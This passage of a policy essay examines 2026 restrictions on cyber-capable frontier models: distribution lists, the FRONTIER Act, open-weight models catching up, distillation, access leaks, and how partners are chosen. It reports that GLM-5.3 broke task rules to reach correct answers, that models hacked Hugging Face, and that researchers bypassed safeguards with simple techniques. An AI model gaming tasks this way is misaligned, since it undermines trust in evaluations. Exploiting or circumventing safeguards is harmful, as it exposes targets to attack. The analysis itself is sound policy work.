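Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and worried that most of the expertise was in companies and universities. The government's shortage of expertise has eased a little, since its testers at CAISI have now examined several frontier models. Speed is still a problem under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire one. The emergency powers have no such delay, so for a year or more the secretary could restrict models without the independent evidence that the verifiers are meant to supply.

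Regulation might also entrench the companies that can afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

Anthropic has an interest here, though Amodei was also asking for a power that officials could use against his own models. How much a law favors large firms depends on its design. Under the FRONTIER Act, the most expensive duties fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, so they would not apply to a start-up. A law requiring every frontier model to pass tests before release would be harder on newcomers, who would have to pay for the tests and stay in business while they waited.

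Large firms could also capture the verifiers. Each of the biggest developers would choose and hire its own verifier, and verifiers would have only a few such customers. The Commerce Department could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the problem every year. But the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. That protection might persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it would also remove one reason to do the work well.

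### Thresholds, and regulating companies instead of models

A threshold based on computing power becomes less effective over time, because better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, eventually fewer than 10²⁶. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act threshold but never lower it. This is odd because the bill also requires the department to consider improvements in efficiency, which are the main reason to lower the threshold.

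The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the amount of computing allowed below the threshold rises without anyone deciding to raise it. Homeland Security would at least update the definitions every year, and could broaden or narrow them. A test of what a model can do, like the NSA's, avoids this problem, but somebody has to run it on each model, and developers can't plan for a secret test.

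Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. A regulator would identify the few firms that spend enough to build frontier models and supervise how they work, including their security, internal tests and honesty about the results. Spending is easier to audit than capability, and a firm couldn't escape oversight by training a slightly smaller model. Supervision would also cover models that no customer has used yet, such as the ones that hacked Hugging Face.

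The FRONTIER Act already bases some of its rules on the company rather than the model. Its heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and spending, and its verifiers would examine the company's governance and internal use of models. But the bill covers only companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold, so the problem with relying on that threshold remains.

Supervision of companies would miss a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model into something dangerous. It also wouldn't settle who should get a particular model. A well-run company can still build one that is too dangerous to sell to everyone, and either the company or the government would then have to choose who gets it first.

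## Does a list keep dangerous capabilities contained?

A distribution list restricts who can use one model, but other models may have the same dangerous capability. A list can fail to contain that capability in four ways. A rival developer can build an equally good model and sell it more widely. A developer of open-weight models can catch up and let anyone download the result. Someone can misuse or steal access at an organization on the list. A competitor can also use distillation, training its own model on the restricted model's answers.

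A list can still be useful even if a dangerous capability eventually spreads, because the argument for giving defenders a head start depends only on attackers getting the capability later. People disagree about how long that delay would be.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

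To measure exploitation, it gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, combined each model's scores into one index, and plotted that index against release dates. The best models' scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

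Some people had thought the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI traced this belief partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI's analysis was independent, but many of the scores came from the developers, and Anthropic built one of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview improved most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

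It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. By Epoch AI's count, 21 notable organizations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was handing out up to $100 million in credits at the time, so the increase may just reflect people searching harder. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw that somebody else has found is easier than finding it. In curl, whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview turned up one minor flaw and four false alarms.

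Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. So in April, Anthropic's list could restrict access to an unusual ability to write exploits, but not to the ability to find flaws, which people could already buy.

### Rivals with the same skill

GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and OpenAI sold it to the public. In July, US government testers at CAISI published scores for both models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). They turned off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities.

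| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. The list therefore restricted access to one important skill, while anyone could pay to use a model with similar general hacking ability.

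Mythos Preview's lead in attacking networks didn't last long either. In April it was the only model to have completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. By July 23, four publicly released closed models had done it too, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Ordinary customers used those models with safeguards on, so the skill was not freely available. But within about three and a half months, the main barrier to public access had shifted from Anthropic's list to the safeguards on several companies' models.

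Anthropic's comparison after the June 12 order was narrower, covering only the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. It also tried eight models, including GPT-5.4 and several older Claude models, on the report's one exploit, and all of them reproduced it.

If that is right, taking Fable 5 off the market didn't keep these particular results from anyone. But Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, and its account doesn't describe what it told each model. That matters because a result is easier to reproduce if you already know where to look. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards but not this claim, and no outside group appears to have published a repeat of the comparison. In *Fable's Return and Fallout*, DeepLearning.AI reported the comparison only as Anthropic's claim and disclosed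 its own tie to Amazon.

The comparison also doesn't measure performance on harder tasks. CAISI's ExploitBench scores show a large gap between Mythos Preview and the weaker models Anthropic used. Both findings can be true, since a weak model can manage an easy exploit and fail at a hard one.

### Open-weight models catch up

The release of an equally capable open-weight model marks the end of containment better than the release of a hosted rival does, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

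Several groups have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks, then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. CAISI (2026) did a similar comparison for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, across all its skills. A Lyptus Research study, summarized by The Decoder, measured models by how long their tasks would take a human hacker. The latest estimate is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

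| Who measured | Open-weight models | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, during 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | Offensive cyber | 5.7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
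| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The rows use different methods, so differences between them don't necessarily show a trend. The gap seems to have narrowed between AISI's two rows, which are the most comparable. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper, with a full run on a simulated network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

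An average lag doesn't predict when an open model will match a particular closed one. Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend, so open models should have taken longer than usual to match it. AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open contender that month, had not repeated it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American tests, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models managed to run arbitrary code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had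 been given access.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came much closer. Z.ai also used a distribution list at first, giving the model only to selected security partners when it was announced on August 14 (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). The company said that the model had become better at finding flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It put the weights online two weeks later, on August 28, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

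Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead means little, because Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym too easy to separate the best models. The ExploitBench result is more worrying, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous version and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. However, Z.ai and CAISI may not have run the test in the same way, and GLM-5.3 still scored below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

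In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said the head start was over, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and gains if people see its own safeguards as better. But CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

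Epoch AI's estimate is a little less alarming, because counting back six or seven months from August gives the best closed models of early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview. There is also some doubt about how well GLM-5.3's scores reflect its skill. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at some multistage attacks but break the rules of other tasks to get the right answer.

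An ordinary laptop can't run GLM-5.3. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware barrier brutal. This would stop a teenager who has only a laptop, but probably not a ransomware gang that can rent servers.

On this evidence, Anthropic's restriction kept an exceptional skill at writing exploits out of freely downloadable models for about five months, or somewhat longer by Epoch AI's measure. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would catch up within 6 to 12 months, but one of them did so in less than three months and published the weights.

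### The exemption for open models

Officials had decided how to treat open models shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. On August 5, Dahlkamp and colleagues reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, that the White House's voluntary framework would not apply to open-weight models at all. The framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot check its wording. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also described the exemption as reported, and as the position "so far".

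Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones. That could justify exempting weaker models, since there is no point in reviewing a model that can't do much harm. But if their account of the exemption is right, it depends on how a developer releases a model, not on what the model can do. An open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would escape review, while a closed model with the same skill would go first to the government and then to partners on a list, even though its developer could still switch it off.

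The exemption changes little for Chinese models, since Z.ai was never likely to show its models to the National Security Agency under a voluntary American scheme. It matters more for any American company that publishes the weights of a powerful model, because officials would have no agreed time to examine the model and ask for a delay. Even a short delay can be useful, and Z.ai chose one on its own.

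The exemption also weakens lists for closed models. If officials restrict a closed model to a list for months while an open one with similar skills can be downloaded, attackers can use the open one. Defenders off the list can use it too, but not the better-supported closed model. Restricting access would then still have most of its drawbacks but less and less benefit.

Supporters of open models point out that defenders use them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached the company in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week the way ransomware crews can. The Hugging Face case shows that a skilled technology company can defend itself with an open model, but it is weaker evidence that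 a hospital could.

### Copying a model from its answers

Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

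The known campaigns have since grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes a September disclosure in which Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one campaign by Alibaba.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that copying was the core of these companies' strategy and that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked quickly. When it launched Kimi K3 on July 16, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total because of the June shutdown.

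Distribution lists work fairly well against this kind of copying. The agencies list Fable 5, which anyone could buy, among the models that Moonshot copied, but they list no version of Mythos. It is harder to send millions of disguised questions to a model with 200 known customers than to one with hundreds of millions of anonymous ones.

Safety classifiers may also help. The Decoder suggests that they explain why Kimi K3 was good at ordinary coding but poor at exploits. Anthropic's classifiers blocked advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could not have collected many answers to train on. This explanation fits the test results, but nobody has shown that it is correct. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

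GLM-5.3 is a problem for the theory. The agencies wrote that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as well as data from Claude Opus models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict hacking requests too, yet Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was good at exploits. Z.ai said the skill had developed faster than it expected. Hacking ability may partly come with general coding ability. If so, blocking the dangerous answers would only slow copiers down, and a developer that sells a filtered version of its listed model to everyone, as Anthropic does, would still be helping them.

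EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures count exchanges but don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. Chinese companies also have good researchers. Anthropic and the US government both have reasons to emphasize copying, since doing so makes China's progress look less earned and supports tighter controls.

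### Leaks from the list

People not on Anthropic's list used Mythos Preview from the day the company announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they were a small group that gained access partly through a member's work for an Anthropic contractor. On April 23 they reportedly still had access. They had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks.

The evidence that this happened is good. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. There is no sign that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still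 cut them off once it knew who they were.

The group seems to have been enthusiasts who collect access to unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service that got in the same way would not have demonstrated its access to a journalist, as this group did. The public learns mostly about intruders who want attention, so the episode is more troubling than the lack of damage suggests.

The access came through a supplier to Anthropic, so vetting the partners more carefully would not have prevented it. No listed partner is known to have used Mythos to attack someone else.

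### Illustration: how the risk of a leak grows with the list

Suppose that each organization on a list independently has a 1% chance of leaking access each year. Each then has a 0.99 chance of avoiding a leak for a year, and the chance that 50 organizations all do so is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39%. With 200 organizations, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

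A leak is less likely if the list is needed for only six months. Under the same assumptions, the chance is about 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200.

The 1% is invented, and the true figure surely varies between members. A bank with a large security team is safer than a small charity that maintains a piece of open-source software. Many members also use the same cloud services and suppliers, which makes their leaks more likely to happen together. If each member's own risk stayed at 1%, this overlap would lower the chance of any leak in a year, but a bad year could expose many members at once.

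The calculation also leaves out leaks from the developer and its contractors, which is where the April access came from, and it treats all leaks as equally serious. The developer can cancel a password that an employee lends to a friend, but it can't revoke access to stolen weights. Most partners never hold the weights, so the 87% is not the chance of permanently losing control of the model.

A developer can reduce the harm from leaks by monitoring how members of the list use the model and giving each one only the functions it needs. But it should still expect the risk to grow as it adds more defenders.

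### Illustration: what a longer lead is worth

Suppose defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month while attackers lack an equally good model. With a three-month lead, defenders would fix 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, of the flaws. With a six-month lead, they would fix 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. The second three months help less than the first because fewer flaws are left. With the lead that Mythos Preview had over GLM-5.3, a little under five months, defenders would fix about 53%.

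These results depend heavily on the 15% rate, which is also invented. Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws suggests a much lower one. Between late May and early November, maintainers patched another 532 flaws, while an average of very roughly 3,000 reported flaws were outstanding. At that rate, about 3% a month, maintainers would fix only 17% of the flaws during a six-month lead. Companies with paid staff probably do better, but doubling the speed of patching could still help as much as doubling the lead.

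The illustration assumes a fixed stock of equally dangerous flaws. In practice, programmers add new ones every day. Defenders also try to fix the worst flaws first, so a lead could remove more of the danger than the percentage suggests. But an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain.

A software flaw can stay dangerous after somebody has written the patch, because companies can take a while to install it. They test patches for crashes and may have to shut systems down. Most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

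Publishing a patch can make things worse for a time, because a capable model can use the patch to work out the flaw it fixes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 more from 21 Windows patches. Each Windows exploit took under six hours. Anthropic's public models could also write exploits from patches with their safeguards off, though less often.

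In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this as well. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before it sends the update to users, and for six releases, GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working exploits at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with the hardware can now do the same, and Anthropic can't prevent it by changing who is on its list. Mozilla can, however, shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

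## How organizations are chosen and who is left out

Each organization that a developer adds to a list is another place where access can leak, so somebody has to decide which defenders are worth the risk. Since April, developers have sometimes made that decision and the US government has sometimes made it, with very different results:

| Date in 2026 | List | Size | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 | Anthropic |
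| June 2 | Additions to Mythos Preview | About 150, in more than 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with US officials |
| June 26 | Mythos 5, partly restored | More than 100, all American | Commerce Department |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 | OpenAI, with government approval |
| September 3 | Daybreak Access, OpenAI's cybersecurity program | 2,000 organizations and workspaces | OpenAI |

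Anthropic said at the time that the June 2 additions brought in industries the first group mostly lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. The Commerce Department's list was narrower. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), it covered major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the release as restoring access, so most of the organizations on the list were probably already Glasswing partners. If so, only about half of the program's partners regained access at first.

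Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, also gave 20 as the number of partners in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI didn't give a number for the preview. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a total of 2,000 for Daybreak, but this isn't comparable with the other numbers. It may count a company more than once, since one company can have several workspaces, and it includes a lower tier whose members can't use OpenAI's specialized cyber models.

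### Three ways onto a list

A developer can invite an organization, an organization can apply and meet the developer's criteria, or officials can choose it.

| | Invitation to Project Glasswing | Application to Anthropic | Application to OpenAI | Government choice, June 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | How much harm an attack on the organization's software could do | Type of work, security, legal environment, and who the work is for | Risk, intended use, and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely | "Diversion risks", with no published detail |
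| Checks | Anthropic's security requirements | ID or business registration, and security controls that get stricter by tier | ID and a physical security key for individuals, a separate process for organizations | Not published |
| Duties | Defensive use, and sharing lessons where possible | Internal use unless Anthropic approves more, and data retention with some exceptions | Reporting changes and suspected misuse, and not sharing access | Not published |
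| If refused | No published appeal | Reapply after seven days | Sometimes another attempt, but support staff can't override the decision | No published appeal |

Most organizations that got Mythos Preview were invited. Anthropic chose most of its June additions by whether an attack on them could affect more than 100 million people, a test that favors suppliers over their customers. A company whose software runs the pumps at thousands of water utilities could meet it, but a small-town utility couldn't. The test is a sensible way to ration a few places, but Anthropic made the estimates itself, and an organization it had overlooked could only ask to join. Many did, and Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which is easier for a bank than for a county hospital.

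An application process is fairer because applicants at least know what to prepare. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can look at the records when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Biologists apply through a separate program.

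Anthropic asks more of organizations that want to write exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission. To get Red Team Access, they must confirm that they run background checks, work on devices they control, restrict outgoing network traffic and use phishing-resistant logins. A penetration-testing firm must also show that it is competent. Anthropic accepts either a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalog. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

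Those requirements are reasonable. Anthropic's software enforces some of the security rules, for example by rejecting long-lived API keys. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's word.

The criteria also leave a lot of room for judgment. In October, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or legally force the organization to give them access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI seems less worried, since it lists defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users. A military cyber unit may defend important networks and also attack other people's, so two careful companies could reasonably disagree about whether to trust it.

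Early members get into Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, more easily than new applicants. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do in the tier below. Glasswing members move into the top tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic says most critical infrastructure organizations working on defense don't need this tier, so some of the organizations it invited in the spring may now have more access than they could get by applying.

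OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak Access. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives approved organizations specialized cyber models, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval. OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier, and that individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI checks individuals' government IDs and signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

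Members also take on legal duties. Under the terms OpenAI was using in August, a customer had to tell OpenAI if the answers in its application changed or if it suspected unauthorized use. If somebody broke the rules with the customer's credentials and a third party made a claim, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap. A large bank can accept that risk, but a small nonprofit hospital's lawyers might advise against signing. OpenAI could also suspend a customer without a refund, at its sole discretion.

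A refused applicant can't do much at either company. Anthropic's seven-day rule lets people try again with better evidence, but Anthropic still makes the decision. OpenAI says its support staff can't explain the checks behind a refusal. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant says OpenAI refused them even though they had passed the ID check and Anthropic had already verified them instantly. OpenAI's support team told the applicant it had no way to escalate the case.

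One complaint proves little, but OpenAI has admitted to a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals' access and made them reapply. Any screening process makes mistakes, but these applicants can't appeal to anyone outside the company. The hearings proposed in the FRONTIER Act are for developers, so they may not help these applicants.

### When officials draw up the list

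The June 26 list was an annex to a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Anthropic. His department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands, and Lutnick decided the safeguards were adequate. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reports on the letter mention no criteria for choosing one organization over another.

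The exemption also covered the foreign employees of listed organizations, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at an unlisted French one. The exemption was at least easier to administer than the June 12 order, which would have required Anthropic to check every user's nationality.

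Outsiders could not easily tell who was making these decisions. On June 18, members of Congress asked who in the administration would decide whether Anthropic could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted an answer by June 26, which was also the day Lutnick approved the list. A day later, it was still unclear which companies would get the model, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati described growing confusion in the industry over what the government wanted from developers.

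By September, the White House had finished its framework but not published it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that nobody outside the administration understood the trusted-partner program. A company can't improve its security to meet a standard it hasn't seen, so it can only try to find someone in Washington who will explain the rules or recommend it.

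Semafor reported that the US was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications company. US intelligence agencies have information that developers don't, and are probably better than Anthropic at judging such links. That is a good reason to let officials object to particular organizations, but they could do so under published criteria while keeping the sensitive evidence secret. Other organizations, such as a hospital in Ohio, should still be able to find out how to apply.

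### What a place on the list is worth

Axios noted in June that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were on Anthropic's list from the first day, but many of their rivals weren't. Axios suggested watching whether companies with access would build products that the rest couldn't match. No one has measured this well yet, and an advantage of a few months may not matter much.

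AI developers also compete with some of the companies they vet. Since August, Anthropic has sold a code scanner that runs on Mythos. That month it was also working with selected partners to put the model in their products. In October, other companies in the verification program could express interest in building such products but couldn't apply. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications, but only for the lowest tier and only for products whose users can't direct the model. Anthropic was thus deciding when competitors could sell something it was already selling, though going slowly may well be safer.

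The unpublished White House framework could also favor large companies. Stan reported in September that more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had argued in a letter that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. A developer that knows how the government reviews models can plan its launch around the review, while one that hasn't seen the rules may lose weeks learning them.

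Knowing how officials choose trusted partners could help an organization get early access. Microsoft probably knows more about this than a small security firm does, because it was in the August briefing on the framework and was also a Glasswing launch partner. Nobody has shown that a company has benefited from this knowledge, and it would be hard to show while the framework is secret.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that developers who give the US government early access may find it easier to win government contracts. It adds that being named a trusted partner may have commercial value in itself. These commercial incentives make a voluntary system harder to refuse. Without a shared standard, each developer also has to negotiate with the government alone, which RUSI thinks leaves developers more exposed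 to political pressure.

### Defenders who are still missing

Small utilities and hospitals can now apply for the lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but many lack the staff to complete the application, set up the secure logins and deal with the results. Given the selection standard Anthropic used in June, its healthcare and water partners were probably mostly large operators and suppliers.

Volunteer software maintainers can also apply as individuals, but they can only get Defense Access, which leaves most of the blocking on advanced tasks in place.

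Academics don't fit the categories well. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organization, but the evidence rules for Red Team Access describe in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams, not research groups that study attacks. OpenAI limits Daybreak Red to approved business and enterprise organizations. Professors who want to check a developer's claims about its cyber model might therefore have to use a version that blocks much of the relevant work. RUSI's research found that independent evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, but nobody has agreed on how much is enough.

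Supporters of lists reply that fifty organizations are easier to secure than fifty thousand, and that others can benefit without having the same access. Some products already give customers only the results, such as patches. In August, OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. By September it was working with more than 35 technology and security services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A hospital that already uses one of these services could benefit without applying for access.

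Developers are also subsidizing access. On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It is prioritizing water and power companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers in the United States. OpenAI is also running a pilot to train the people who would use the models, in partnership with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments defend their systems.

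Support aimed only at open-source software is smaller. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers fix flaws and automate parts of the work. OpenAI has put $17 million into credits and direct support. It is also reviewing 41 projects with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts help check the model's findings before maintainers have to handle them.

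Much of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is access to its own products, which presumably costs the company less to provide than it charges customers. The figure also doesn't show how many utilities have fixed anything. According to the form in OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. OpenAI also said that utilities serving more than half of the US population came to a recent meeting, but as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out, that figure measures attendance.

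Subsidies also don't remove the conflict between keeping a list secure and opening it to small organizations. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived API keys even in its lowest tier. These rules are sensible, but a clinic that can't meet them probably also badly needs help. Paying for its security upgrade would help it more than credits for a model it isn't allowed to use.

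### Organizations in other countries

Foreign organizations' access depends on the US government as well as on the developer. Anthropic announced its June additions the day Trump signed his executive order. Ten days later the foreign partners lost access to Anthropic's newest models, and they were not on the June 26 list. Since then the developers have tried to widen access again. OpenAI planned to extend its $1 billion program to partner countries within weeks of launching it in the United States, though Daybreak still isn't available in every region. In October, Anthropic was still working with the US government to make more organizations abroad eligible.

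RUSI argues that once access becomes a national security question, a few people decide who gets it, using criteria that outsiders can't see. It accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention and doesn't object to governments examining models. The EU's AI Act, for example, is a published law that lets the European Commission's AI Office request information and test a model. Trump's order instead relies on a classified threshold, and the US government sees the model before any other country does.

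RUSI predicts that some governments will try harder to build their own models, and that others will rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is already the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI program builds on it. If the United States withholds its best models from friendly countries to protect those models from China, Chinese developers could gain customers.

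Some of RUSI's examples are older than the restrictions, however. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, two months before Project Glasswing. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package, which includes open-source tools and more computing infrastructure, came only a few days after the June 12 order, so work on it must have begun earlier. The push for independence began before the restrictions, but they gave its supporters a very good example. In Britain, a group that includes the defense company BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

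Allied governments complained in June but seem to have had little influence. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI says that they didn't discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

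A hospital abroad planning next year's security work may find a weaker open model such as GLM-5.3 a safer choice than a place on an American list that the US government can revoke.

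## Can the US government legally impose a list?

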